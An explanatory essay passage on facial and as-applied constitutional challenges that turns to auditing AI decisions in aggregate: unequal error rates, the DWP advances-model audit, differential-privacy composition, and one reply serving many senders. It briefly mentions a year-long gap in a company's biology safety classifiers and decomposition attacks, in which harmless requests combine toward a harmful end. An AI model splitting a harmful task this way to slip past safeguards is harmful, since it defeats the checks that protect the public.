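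In *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood of Northern New England* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that remedy aside. Justice O'Connor wrote that courts should try not to undo more of a legislature's work than necessary. A court could instead forbid the state to enforce the law in medical emergencies. In 2022 the Court overruled the abortion precedents behind the case, but the reasoning about remedies doesn't depend on them.

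Courts can go only so far in striking down some applications of a law and keeping the rest, because a judge who draws too elaborate a line ends up writing a new law. The Court gave an example of an easy line from an earlier case. It had struck down a ban on displays around its own building only as the ban applied to the public sidewalks, and its previous decisions had already distinguished sidewalks from buildings. When the line is hard to draw, that job belongs to legislators.

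The judge also has to ask whether the legislature would have preferred what is left of the law to no law. New Hampshire pointed to a clause in the law meant to preserve its valid parts. The doctor and clinics who had sued replied that the legislators would have preferred no law to one with a health exception added by a judge. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to decide.

The principle of saving as much of a law as possible has a drawback, which the Court acknowledged by quoting a warning from 1876. If judges always save the valid part, a legislature can "set a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and leave the courts to work out whom the law may actually reach. Until they do, everyone the law covers has to live with it. The overbreadth doctrine responds to much the same worry.

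### *Moody* and the whole range of applications

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large internet platforms remove, rank and label what users post. Both laws also required platforms to give users reasons for certain decisions. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, brought facial challenges to both laws. One federal appeals court kept most of Florida's law on hold, and another let Texas's law go ahead on the ground that content moderation isn't speech.

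In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out two appeals court decisions because neither court had properly analysed a facial challenge. Justice Kagan described the proper analysis in two steps.

The judge first works out which companies the law regulates and which of their activities it covers. The Florida and Texas laws seemed to reach beyond the main feeds on Facebook and YouTube, but it was unclear how far. They might have covered direct messages, the way Gmail filters email, customer reviews on the marketplace Etsy, or payments between friends on Venmo. The federal government's lawyer told the Court that her team had been asking itself whether Gmail was included.

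The judge then decides which of these applications are unconstitutional and weighs them against the rest. A platform that chooses and ranks posts for a feed is doing something like a newspaper editor's job, which the First Amendment protects. A platform that delivers a private message may not be doing that kind of editing. So the same rule could be invalid for the feed and valid for the messages.

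Both lower courts went wrong at the first step. The companies and the states argued almost entirely about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and the judges focused on the same two features, reaching opposite answers to the same narrow question. In effect, each court decided an as-applied challenge by Facebook and then used the answer to judge a whole law. The justices couldn't correct the error themselves because the parties had gathered too little evidence about the other services and features the laws might cover.

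The majority wrote that Texas was unlikely to be able to enforce its law against the main feeds, the application everyone had argued about, because a state may not override a private editor's choices to rebalance public debate. NetChoice thus had a strong case on the application it cared about most. The Court still threw out the appeals court ruling NetChoice had won against Florida's law, for lack of evidence about applications that hardly anyone had mentioned.

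The weighing step is hard because the Court didn't say what counts as one application. Facebook's users share more than 100 billion messages a day. If each message counts as one application, a company's messaging service could outweigh everything else, but if each service counts as one, the News Feed and a minor events page weigh the same. Justice Kagan acknowledged that the feeds might be the main thing the laws regulate and "should have just that weight", which suggests that importance matters as well as number. Two careful judges could still reach different answers from the same list of applications.

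### *B.P.J.*: when a rule fits most people

The most recent big dispute is about laws that sort people into groups. Under the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, judges check how well the sorting serves the law's purpose. Most laws need only a rational connection to that purpose (rational-basis review). If a law sorts people by race, courts require a nearly perfect fit (strict scrutiny). The test for sex is in between, and requires the classification to be "substantially related" to an "important" government objective (intermediate scrutiny).

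West Virginia passed a law in 2021 that limits girls' school sports teams to students it classifies as female based on their biology at birth. B. P. J., a transgender student who had taken puberty blockers and later hormones, sued to join the girls' running teams. The Court decided the case together with a similar one from Idaho.

The plaintiffs accepted that a state may have separate teams and may generally keep students it classes as male off the girls' teams for safety and fair competition. They argued that these reasons do not apply to transgender athletes who have had treatment like theirs. The experts disagreed about whether such athletes keep a physical advantage. The trial court ruled for West Virginia without resolving that disagreement, and an appeals court then sent the constitutional claim back for more fact-finding.

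Dorf on Law's *A Cloudy Transgender Athletes SCOTUS Argument With a Possible Silver Lining* (2026), a commentary by the constitutional scholar Michael Dorf, sets out the states' reply. The states say that about 99% of the people their laws exclude are not transgender, and that nobody disputes the laws are valid for them. They argue that this fit is far better than intermediate scrutiny requires. If the remaining 1% can win an exemption, the states are in effect held to a perfect fit, because someone can always find a small enough group for which a law works badly.

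The justices were unsure about this at the oral argument in January. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The As-Applied/Facial Fad Comes for the Equal Protection Clause*, a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces much of the exchange. Justice Kagan found the precedents "surprisingly sparse". Justice Barrett worried that as-applied claims were at odds with intermediate scrutiny, since every classification covers too much or too little. Justice Jackson had the opposite worry, that the Court keeps telling people facial challenges are very hard to win and might now close off as-applied claims as well.

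In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*, decided on June 30, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both laws. Justice Kavanaugh wrote the opinion for a six-justice majority. Under that opinion, courts judge a classification by how it relates to the general problem the state is trying to solve, not by how well it serves the state's aims in an individual case. If the classification fits the problem well enough in general, the state doesn't have to make exceptions for particular athletes or subclasses. The majority therefore thought the plaintiffs would lose even if they were right about the science.

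Under the majority's approach, if the state's reasons don't apply to "an especially large subclass" of the people a law covers, that may show that the classification as a whole fits too poorly. But a court can't rule separately on the law's application to that subclass. The majority called the as-applied claim a backdoor argument for strict scrutiny.

Its other main reason was administrability, meaning whether judges could run a system of exemptions. They would have to assess how treatment had affected each athlete, then compare that athlete's size, strength, speed and other traits with those of others in the same sport. The majority called this "an almost impossible task" and thought legislatures and schools better placed to draw the line. It also asked why a boy who isn't transgender, but is no faster or stronger than a typical girl, shouldn't get an exemption too.

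Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented on the constitutional claim. She would have sent the case back for a finding on the disputed facts, and took no position on who should win. She argued that the Court had long considered discrete groups that a sex classification doesn't fit.

Her main example was a New York law that let an unmarried mother, but not an unmarried father, veto the adoption of their child. The Court held the law invalid for a father who had a substantial relationship with his children (*Caban v. Mohammed*, 1979), but valid for a father who had never established one with his daughter (*Lehr v. Robertson*, 1983). She also relied on the 1996 decision that opened the Virginia Military Institute to women. The Court accepted that most women might not want or be suited to the institute's harsh training, but still ruled for the women who wanted it and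 were suited to it.

The majority answered that *Caban* had used one father's situation to illustrate a bad classification and had never granted an as-applied exception. But the Court had described *Caban* in *Lehr* much as Justice Sotomayor did, so the majority had to say that the earlier description was wrong. She also noted that Justice Stevens had lost in *Caban* when he argued in dissent that a small group that the classification fit poorly shouldn't be enough.

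The majority fears endless exemptions, but the two opinions partly address different kinds of claims. The majority's best examples involve comparing individuals, while the dissent defends claims only by "readily identifiable, discrete subclasses". Under the dissent's approach, a state could still refuse an exception that would endanger its aims or, perhaps, cost too much to administer. From 2016 until the ban, West Virginia assessed transgender athletes case by case, with schools deciding first and an athletics board hearing disputes. That makes case-by-case assessment look more feasible, although schools and sports officials did it, and the majority objected partly to judges taking on that work.

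Dorf argued after the hearing that convenience doesn't count for much under intermediate scrutiny, though it does under rational-basis review. The Court once upheld a New York transit rule against employing anyone who used narcotic drugs, including people doing well on methadone (a treatment for addiction) who posed no special safety risk. The employer didn't have to distinguish them from other users. Dorf on Law doubts that a state can do the same when it classifies by sex, but Justice Sotomayor's opinion allows that a heavy enough burden might matter.

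Dorf on Law's *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* criticises the decision itself. Dorf takes the worry about strict scrutiny seriously, but thinks that the precedents allow as-applied claims and that the majority's footnote about them is inadequate. He also finds a logical error in the majority's response to the plaintiffs' second claim, that the laws discriminate against transgender people as such. The majority held that the laws classify only by sex, and added that they would survive anyway "for the reasons already explained". But those reasons depended on how well the laws fit everyone they exclude. If the laws classify by transgender status, their fit should be judged only for transgender athletes, without counting the other 99% of people excluded.

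Suppose a law excludes 10,000 students, 100 of whom are transgender, and the state's reasons turn out not to apply to 60 of those 100. The law fits badly for 0.6% of all the students it excludes, but for 60% of the transgender students. The two figures differ only because the judge divides by a different group. Dorf's objection seems right, but it doesn't address the majority's first answer, that these laws don't classify by transgender status at all. He rejects that answer too, and considers it the core problem with the decision.

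### One law under each test

Suppose a law has 1,000 kinds of application, and 300 of them are invalid.

| Test | What happens to the law | What someone in one of the 300 can do |
|---|---|---|
| *Salerno* | It stands, because 700 kinds are valid | Bring an as-applied challenge |
| *Broadrick*, for speech | It may fall, if 300 is "substantial" beside 700 | Benefit from a facial ruling, or challenge the one application |
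| *Washington State Grange* | It stands if the 300 are only predictions | Sue once there is a real case |
| *Ayotte* | It loses the 300 and keeps the 700, if the cut is simple and the legislature would want the rest | Rely on the court's order |
| *Moody*, for speech | It stands on a simple count, but perhaps not on a weighted one | Challenge the one application |
| *B.P.J.*, for a sex classification | It may fall, if the 300 form an "especially large subclass" | Nothing, unless the whole classification falls |

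Under *Salerno*, at least on the literal wording, the law would stand even if 999 of the 1,000 kinds of application were invalid. The speech cases are less clear, because neither *Broadrick* nor *Moody* gives a number for "substantial", and 300 invalid kinds against 700 valid ones could well be "substantial" in ordinary English. But in *Moody* the Court also wrote that a law falls only if its invalid applications "substantially outweigh" the valid ones, and 300 doesn't outweigh 700.

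Counting individual events instead of kinds of application might change the result if some kinds come up more often than others. Suppose a law has 300 invalid kinds of application that each arise 100 times a year, and 700 valid kinds that each arise 10 times. The law then produces 30,000 invalid applications a year and 7,000 valid ones, a ratio of more than four to one. A challenger would want the court to count events, while the state would prefer to count kinds because most of them are valid.

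Under *Ayotte*, what the 300 have in common matters more. If they are all medical emergencies, a judge can exclude them in a sentence. If nothing connects them, the judge would need something like 300 separate exceptions, and the Court told judges to leave that sort of rewriting to legislators.

*B.P.J.* doesn't quite fit the example. Under the majority's approach, the 300 would be applications in which the state's reasons don't hold, but they would still be lawful as long as the classification fits well enough overall. Hashim Mooppan, who argued for the federal government, said in an exchange reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy that such a law "is constitutional even though it's overbroad". When Justice Kagan pressed him, he imagined a law that fitted two thirds of men and conceded that the other third would "maybe" have a claim. Three hundred in 1,000 is just under a third. Under the dissent's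 approach the number would matter much less, and even 10 in 1,000 could win an exemption if they formed a recognisable group and the state had no good reason to refuse one.

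## Do courts follow their own rules, and what explains the choice?

The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that facial challenges are and should be rare, and for years most legal scholars agreed. In *Fact and Fiction About Facial Challenges*, Fallon (2011) counted cases and found that facial challenges are not rare in the Supreme Court. He acknowledges that he had accepted parts of the usual view in earlier articles.

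### What the count found

Fallon and his research assistants reviewed every case the Court decided in six terms, spaced five years apart. (A term is the Court's working year, which begins in October.) They called a challenge facial if success would have left the law, or the challenged provision, with no valid applications. They called any other challenge to a law as-applied. Of the 619 cases, 132 contained a ruling on one or both kinds of challenge.

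| Term | Facial challenges that succeeded | As-applied challenges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 11 of 22 (50%) | 4 of 13 (31%) |
| 1989 | 4 of 22 (18%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| 1994 | 7 of 11 (64%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| 1999 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| 2004 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 2009 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| All six | 39 of 89 (44%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

Facial challenges outnumbered as-applied ones in every term. *Salerno*, decided in 1987, doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect, since the success rate for facial challenges was low in 1989 but higher in 1999 than before the decision.

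The gap between the 44% success rate for facial challenges and the 38% rate for as-applied challenges is weak evidence that facial challenges do better. Four more wins would have put as-applied challenges ahead, and they did better in three of the six terms. Success rates also depend on which cases reach the Court. Lawyers may save facial challenges for the worst laws, and the justices choose most of the cases they hear. So a typical facial challenge doesn't have a 44% chance of success, but the Court clearly isn't following a rule under which such challenges almost never win.

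Fallon acknowledges in his appendix that the coding took a lot of judgment, because the justices often don't say which kind of challenge they are deciding. In one case, Michigan charged a flat $100 fee for trucks that did any hauling within the state, and truckers who also worked across state lines objected. Their argument would have left the fee valid for purely local trucks, but the Court wrote about "the fee" in general, so Fallon coded the case as a defeat for both kinds of challenge. When the Court struck down a law in similarly general language, he counted a facial win, even if he could imagine a later court upholding some applications of the law. His count therefore partly measures how broadly the justices write.

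He made other choices that another researcher might not have made. If one facial challenge in a case succeeded and two failed, he recorded a success. He left out cases in which the Court avoided the constitutional question by interpreting the law in the challenger's favour, as well as unwritten policies, such as the California prison system's practice of segregating new inmates by race. Different choices could easily eliminate a six-point gap in success rates, but would probably not reverse a lead of 89 to 56.

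### Reasons, severability and ripeness

Every challenge starts with a person arguing that the government can't enforce a law against her. Fallon argues that if the court agrees, the reach of its ruling depends largely on the reason it gives. He imagines a law that requires life in prison without parole for possessing an ounce of marijuana. The defendant has just turned sixteen, has no criminal record, does well at school and bought the drug for her father with his money. If the court relied on all these facts together, its ruling would help almost nobody else. If it relied on her age alone, the ruling would help every defendant under eighteen. If it held the sentence too harsh for anyone, the law would be invalid in every case, whether or not the judge used the word "facial".

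In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court held that separate schools are inherently unequal, a reason that applied to every segregated school system in the country. It could have ruled against segregation only where black children had materially worse schools. Fallon thinks the Court has to give broad reasons like the one in *Brown* fairly often, because lower courts and officials need rules they can use.

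The justices' views on how broadly to rule tend to follow their views on the right at stake. In 2007 the more conservative justices insisted on as-applied challenges to a federal ban on one method of abortion, and the liberals wanted to strike down the whole ban. Three years later, in the campaign finance case *Citizens United*, the two sides swapped positions.

The choice also depends on severability, which is whether a court can remove a law's bad applications and leave the rest standing. Fallon finds that the Court assumes it can do this later when the bad applications are few and unusual, but otherwise generally wants to see where it would draw the line. Many scholars had assumed that courts can always sever later. In a 1985 obscenity case, the problem was the word "lust", so the Court struck down the law only insofar as that word covered a normal interest in sex. When no such line is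 available, the Court is more likely to strike down the whole law.

Inattention explains some of the pattern. In 2000 the Court struck down an entire abortion law because it lacked a health exception. Later, in *Ayotte*, it told the lower courts to handle the same kind of omission more narrowly, and explained that nobody in the earlier case had asked for a narrower remedy.

Fallon's remaining explanation is ripeness. A dispute is ripe when a court knows enough to decide it, and judges weigh that against the hardship that waiting would cause. In *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board* (2008), voters challenged an Indiana law requiring photo identification at the polls. Three justices thought the evidence was good enough to strike it down, and three would have upheld it in every application. The other three didn't know how many people would struggle to get identification, or how badly, so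 they rejected the facial challenge but left people free to bring as-applied ones.

Fallon complains that the Court tends to present a ruling that a challenge is premature as if it were a final rejection. A finding that the evidence is too thin shouldn't make a law valid, and challengers should be able to try again with a better record. Someone who clears the benefits agency's AI agent after a month because few claimants have complained risks the same confusion. People who sue before a law is enforced against them can come back later, but a defendant on trial under the law may have no later chance, so the court has to rule on her facial challenge if her other arguments fail.

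### Rival theories

Long before Fallon's count, Dorf (1994) argued in *Facial Challenges to State and Federal Statutes* that the *Salerno* test was wrong. The Court had defended it by observing that one conceivable bad application shouldn't invalidate a law. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that one good application should save a law, and many laws fall between those extremes. The test would also make facial challenges pointless, because anyone who can show that a law is invalid in all circumstances can show, with far less work, that it is invalid in her own.

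Dorf also argues that courts may not punish anyone under an invalid law, even for something a valid law could have prohibited. In an example he borrows from the law professor Henry Monaghan, the constitution protects dancing in bars unless the dancer is barefoot, and a state bans all dancing in bars. The state can convict a barefoot dancer only if a court treats the ban as two laws, one for barefoot dancers and one for everybody else, and discards the second. Dorf argues that *Salerno* works only if courts can always split a law this way.

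*Orr v. Orr* (1979) suggests that the Court doesn't always assume so. Alabama courts could order husbands to pay alimony after a divorce, but not wives. Mr Orr, who faced a contempt charge for not paying, objected to the unequal treatment. The state could have fixed the inequality by making women liable too, and he would still have owed the money. If the Court had presumed the state would do this, it would have had no reason to hear him. It heard him because otherwise a state could make any law that covers too few people immune from challenge. This is good evidence against *Salerno* as a general rule, though it is weaker evidence about laws that cover too many people, which is the more common complaint.

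Isserles (1998), in *Overcoming Overbreadth*, thinks critics like Dorf have misread the "no set of circumstances" test. They take it as an instruction to examine a law's applications one by one. Isserles thinks it describes what follows when the law's own terms are defective, since no application of a defective rule can be valid. He calls an attack on the terms a "valid rule" challenge, and distinguishes it from an overbreadth challenge, which adds up the invalid applications of a rule whose terms are otherwise sound.

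*Salerno* fits this reading rather well. Dorf pointed out that the Court could have ended the case by naming one defendant whom a judge could validly hold, such as someone certain to flee whatever the bail. Instead, the Court examined the Bail Reform Act's purpose and terms, asking whether Congress meant it as a punishment and whether its procedures guarded against mistakes. If Congress had meant to punish people before trial, even detaining the most dangerous defendant would have been invalid.

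*R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) supports Isserles even more strongly. The city had banned symbols known to arouse anger on the basis of race, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court read the ban as covering only "fighting words", which a city may prohibit altogether. Everyone convicted would therefore have said something the city could have punished under a different law, and someone counting the ban's applications would have found none that punished protected speech. The Supreme Court still struck down the ban, because it singled out some fighting words for their content.

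But Fallon doubts that the two kinds of challenge can be kept separate. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let young women buy weak beer but not young men of the same age. The state's reason was that young men were more likely to drink and drive. Some laws that treat the sexes differently are valid, so the justices had to look beyond the wording and consider how often the generalisation was wrong across many applications. Fallon is right about that, but part of Isserles' distinction still holds, because evidence about applications can support a verdict about a rule.

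In *Rights Against Rules* (1998), the law professor Matthew Adler takes the focus on rules much further, arguing that there is "no such thing as a true as-applied constitutional challenge" because every challenge concerns the validity of a rule. Fallon, who quotes this line, accepts that the justices usually think in rules but rejects Adler's conclusion.

A 1912 Supreme Court case illustrates the disagreement between Fallon and Adler. A Mississippi law made railways pay a $25 penalty if they failed to settle small claims for lost or damaged freight within sixty days. A vinegar company had a valid claim for $4.76. The railway objected that the law would also punish it for contesting bad claims, but the Court refused to consider "imaginary" cases. On Fallon's account, the law contained several smaller rules, including one for valid claims and one for frivolous claims, and the first could stand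 even if the second fell. Adler could reply that a smaller rule is still a rule. But if courts can divide a law into small enough rules, striking one down has the same effect as an as-applied ruling, and the disagreement is mostly about words.

Nicholas Rosenkranz's *The Subjects of the Constitution* (2010) starts by asking who violated the constitution. If the legislature did so by enacting a law, the violation was complete that day, and the facts of later cases shouldn't matter. Those facts matter a great deal if an official violated the constitution while enforcing a law.

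This approach makes sense of *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because Congress lacked the power to pass it. The Court could have kept the ban for guns that had crossed state lines, which may be most guns. Fallon says it didn't because narrowing the ban this way would have taken more creativity than the justices thought they were obliged to show. But where Lopez's gun had been is irrelevant if the only question is whether Congress exceeded its power when it passed the ban.

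*United States v. Georgia* (2006) is much harder to explain that way. A paraplegic prisoner sued the state for damages under federal disability law. The Court unanimously let his claims proceed where Georgia's conduct had itself violated the constitution, and left open whether Congress could authorise his other claims. It apparently saw no need to decide whether Congress had violated the constitution by enacting the law as a whole.

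Fallon's own account fits more of the cases but is much looser. He describes his generalisations about severability as "not falsifiable by one or even a few counterexamples". That is fair for a description of what judges tend to do, but it makes the account less useful for predicting the next case.

### What narrow rulings cost

Scholars also disagree about how much harm the Court does by preferring narrow rulings. Gillian Metzger's *Facial and As-Applied Challenges Under the Roberts Court* (2009) describes a turn towards as-applied claims under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005. She seems fairly comfortable with keeping total invalidation unusual, and in a passage Fallon quotes, she calls cases that require it "relatively (and appropriately) rare". Fallon found no sharp break in the 2009 term, but that was the only Roberts term in his survey and had just ten facial and as-applied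 challenges combined, so the shift Metzger describes could be real without showing up in his totals.

*Defacing Democracy* (2009), by Nathaniel Persily and Jennifer Rosenberg, examines the change in election law and argues, as Fallon does, that a failed facial challenge like the one in *Washington State Grange* shouldn't rule out another. But, as with the unprinted ballots, the election may be over before anyone has the evidence. Justice Ginsburg raised a similar problem in her dissent in the 2007 abortion case. She thought a ruling on the whole ban was the only practical way to ensure that women could get the safest procedure.

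Caitlin Borgmann, another law professor, argues that facial rulings hold legislatures accountable, which would address the 1876 warning about overly broad laws. Isserles notes that the overbreadth doctrine has a similar secondary purpose, to encourage more careful drafting of laws that affect speech.

Justice Scalia argued the other side in 1992, when the Court declined to review a ruling against Guam's ban on nearly all abortions. He objected that facial rulings prevent a state from punishing people it may validly punish, and stop courts and officials from narrowing a law over time. Those are real drawbacks. But Guam's ban plainly conflicted with the precedents of the time, and he would have let it survive a facial challenge because it could validly apply to some late abortions. Women earlier in pregnancy would then have needed as-applied rulings, with very little time to get them.

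The word "facial" can also make a ruling sound more powerful than it is. Fallon gives the example of a doctor in Massachusetts who persuades the federal courts there that a national abortion law is invalid on its face. If the Supreme Court doesn't take the case, prosecutors elsewhere can still charge other doctors. Fallon concludes that the practical effect of a ruling depends on which court issued it, whom the order covers and which other courts must follow it. A facial ruling from a lower court may therefore constrain a legislature less than a narrow one from the Supreme Court.

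### Bad rules and bad execution

These disputes rest on a distinction between a defect in a rule and a defect in its execution. Dorf illustrates bad execution with a hypothetical judge who follows every procedure in the Bail Reform Act but finds a defendant dangerous partly because of her race. The judge has violated the Constitution, but nothing in the Act required him to consider race, so rewriting it wouldn't solve the problem. Alabama's alimony law was itself defective, because a judge who applied it perfectly would still have treated men and women unequally.

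A natural way to tell them apart is to imagine that everyone carries out the rule perfectly and see whether the problem remains. This test works for bail and alimony, but it can clear rules that invite abuse. Isserles describes cases in which the Court struck down permit laws because they gave officials unlimited discretion over speech. One law let city officials decide who could put newspaper racks on public property. A fair official might have handled every application well, but the law did not stop an unfair one from refusing newspapers that criticised the mayor. The benefits agency's policy would have the same defect if it let the AI agent stop any payment for any reason.

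Unwritten practices are harder to classify as policies or individual actions. California prisons segregated new inmates without a written rule, but the practice was hardly a single guard's mistake. The gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers was similar. It lasted about a year, and by then it was part of the arrangement the company actually ran, so it belonged to the deployment policy. Someone who read only the description of the company's safeguards might instead call it a failure of execution, since the classifiers were supposed to block dangerous content.

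## What does judging action by action miss?

Suppose an official at the benefits agency reads the AI agent's decisions one at a time and judges each one correctly. She could still miss a lot, because some faults exist only across many decisions.

### Unequal errors

If the agent wrongly refuses 2% of the agency's million claims a year, it makes 20,000 wrong refusals. The error rate might be the same for everyone. Or the agent might wrongly refuse 1.5% of a group of 900,000 claimants (13,500 people) and 6.5% of the other 100,000 (6,500 people). The total is the same, but claimants in the smaller group are then more than four times as likely as those in the larger group to lose money they are owed. In both cases, each wrong refusal looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a misread payslip or an overlooked record.

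Reading a small random sample doesn't help much. In 500 claims the official would expect about ten wrong refusals, roughly seven from the larger group and three from the smaller. If the error rates were equal, three or more of the ten would still come from the smaller group about 7% of the time by chance. In 2,000 claims she would expect 27 and 13, a split that would almost never happen by chance. But reading that many would take more than 300 hours at ten minutes a claim, and it only works if she knows who belongs to which group.

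Appeals can be even less informative. Suppose that, of the people wrongly refused, one in five appeals in the larger group but only one in twenty in the smaller. The appeals desk reverses 2,700 refusals from the larger group and 325 from the smaller. The smaller group makes up 10% of the claimants and 11% of the reversals, so nothing looks wrong.

Two groups can have equal error rates and still be treated unequally. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that one group may get mostly the mistakes that help people and another mostly the mistakes that hurt them. If the agent overpays 2% of one group and wrongly refuses 2% of the other, comparing the error rates won't reveal the difference.

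The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, early payments to people starting on the country's main working-age benefit. The model refers high-risk requests to a caseworker, who approves or refuses them. DWP's audit, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), analysed requests the model had scored between April 2024 and March 2025, keeping at most one per claimant. It compared how often the model referred each group and how often those referrals were correct, counting a referral as correct if the caseworker refused the advance.

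| Group | Referral rate | Share of referrals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 35–44 (comparison group) | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals (compared with UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and was right about them much less often. DWP gives only ratios, but they are enough to put a floor under the gap in wrong referrals. If a share p of the referrals in the comparison group were correct, the ratio of wrong referrals is

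2.80 × (1 − 0.58p) ÷ (1 − p)

This is above 2.80 for any p between 0 and 1. By the same reasoning, the model wrongly referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, even though its referrals were about equally accurate for both.

No caseworker could have seen this from the files. DWP doesn't tell caseworkers the risk rating or whether a case came from the model, and it mixes in some low-risk requests. That is a sensible way to stop them from simply trusting the model, but it also keeps them from noticing whom the model picks. A 60-year-old claimant had little reason to suspect a pattern either, because referred requests that caseworkers approved were typically delayed by only one day.

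DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, mainly because a person makes every decision. It also promised to retrain the model. Human decisions protect honest claimants from an automatic refusal, but they can't make claimants equally likely to be checked. The same question arises with a newer model, described in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), which helps choose existing claims for review while staff again make all the decisions.

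The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, also looked into the advances model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA closed the case after DWP shared classified material with it and assured it that the model doesn't use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. But a model can treat two groups differently without using the characteristic that separates them, and the 2.27 in DWP's own table measures results.

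Sometimes no one can tell which individuals an unequal system has harmed. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 entries in the hiring pipeline of Barcelona's public employment agency from 2017 to 2022. Analysts there searched for candidates on a commercial platform and drew up shortlists for employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs in the middle salary band, 7.43% of women reached the shortlist, compared with 9.45% of men.

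More than nine in ten candidates of either sex were not shortlisted, so a woman who was rejected had no reason to find it strange. If women had been shortlisted at the men's rate, about 20 more in every 1,000 would have been chosen, and nobody can say which 20. The data didn't include qualifications or work experience, so some of the gap may have a legitimate explanation. The gap is also a difference in selection rates, not error rates. But a reviewer who examined the rejected women one by one would have had even less evidence.

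### Harm that adds up

Some outputs are harmless individually but do a lot of harm together. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person, has an exact rule for this. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006.

Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person. An organisation publishes results using a procedure M that adds random noise. The procedure has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every set S of possible results,

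P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is 0.1, then e^0.1 is about 1.105, so including the person can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. An observer who began with even odds that she was in the database could become at most 52.5% sure.

Under the composition rule, the privacy losses from repeated releases add up. If each release uses fresh noise and can multiply the observer's odds by up to e^0.1, then 100 releases can multiply them by up to e^10, or about 22,000. The observer who began with even odds could then be more than 99.99% sure.

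Suppose the agency publishes the number of disability claimants in a village every week, with enough noise to give each release a privacy loss of 0.1. With the standard kind of noise, a single figure is typically off by about 14, which is plenty to hide one person. If the true number stays the same for 100 weeks, anyone can average the figures and get an estimate that is typically off by only about 1.4.

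The total of 10 is a ceiling, and an observer will usually learn much less. A refined version of the rule gives a total of about 6.3 for the same 100 releases, if one accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. But an auditor who examined only the 57th release would find a privacy loss of 0.1, the same as in the other 99, and would have no reason to object. The auditor could notice the problem only by keeping a running total. Organisations that use differential privacy do this with a "privacy budget", which is a rule for the whole series of releases.

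Few other harms from AI can be measured in a unit as convenient as ε, and philosophers disagree about whether tiny harms to many people add up in the same way. Still, the basic problem is common. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a form of misuse in which requests that are harmless alone can together serve a harmful end.

Disadvantages can also multiply across several stages. Galdón-Clavell notes that a candidate who is slightly less likely to appear in search results may also be less likely to get a human review, and then much less likely to reach a shortlist. A common American benchmark treats a group as adversely affected if its selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage meets the benchmark. But their overall rate is 0.9 × 0.9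 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the men's, so the process as a whole fails the benchmark.

The damage may even happen after the AI system has finished. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that judging a model's outputs alone is insufficient for this reason. For example, speech recognition works less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A misheard word is trivial in a voice message, but if courts use the software for transcripts, the mistakes enter the official record and can affect later rulings.

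### One reply to many senders

If two people send a model the same words and it has nothing else to go on, it can't tell them apart, so it will tend to answer both the same way. So in choosing how to reply to a message, the model (or whoever trains it) is choosing a policy for everyone who might send that message.

Suppose 10,000 people a month write to the benefits agency's agent saying they have changed banks and want their money paid into a new account. About 9,900 are honest claimants, and 100 are thieves using someone else's login. If the agent makes every change immediately, and each theft costs a household £900, the thieves take £90,000 a month. If phoning each claimant's registered number would stop the thefts, the calls are worth making as long as the time and trouble for each honest claimant comes to less than about £9.

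Now suppose the same 10,000 people ask which documents the agency accepts as proof of address. The thieves also want this information, but the list is on the agency's website, so refusing would inconvenience 9,900 people without stopping any of the thieves. The proportion of bad senders is the same in both examples, but the replies should differ because the possible harm and the value to honest senders differ. If the possible harm is large enough, weighing it against that value can justify refusing a request that nearly everyone makes innocently.

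A reviewer who sees only one transcript can easily misjudge whether the agent should have called. If the claimant was honest, the phone call looks like pointless bureaucracy. If the claimant was a thief and the agent didn't call, the agent looks reckless. But both transcripts open with the same message, and the agent had no way of knowing which kind of claimant sent it, so the right response to that message is the same in both cases.

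Numbers also matter because copies of a model share the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the agency handles 60,000 student claims, and anyone reading the rule on study grants has a 5% chance of misunderstanding it. If 100 caseworkers read the rule independently and share the claims equally, about five of them will get it wrong, affecting around 3,000 claims. Having copies of one model handle all the claims gives the same average but a far greater risk of disaster, with a 95% chance that no claim is affected and a 5% chance that all 60,000 are.

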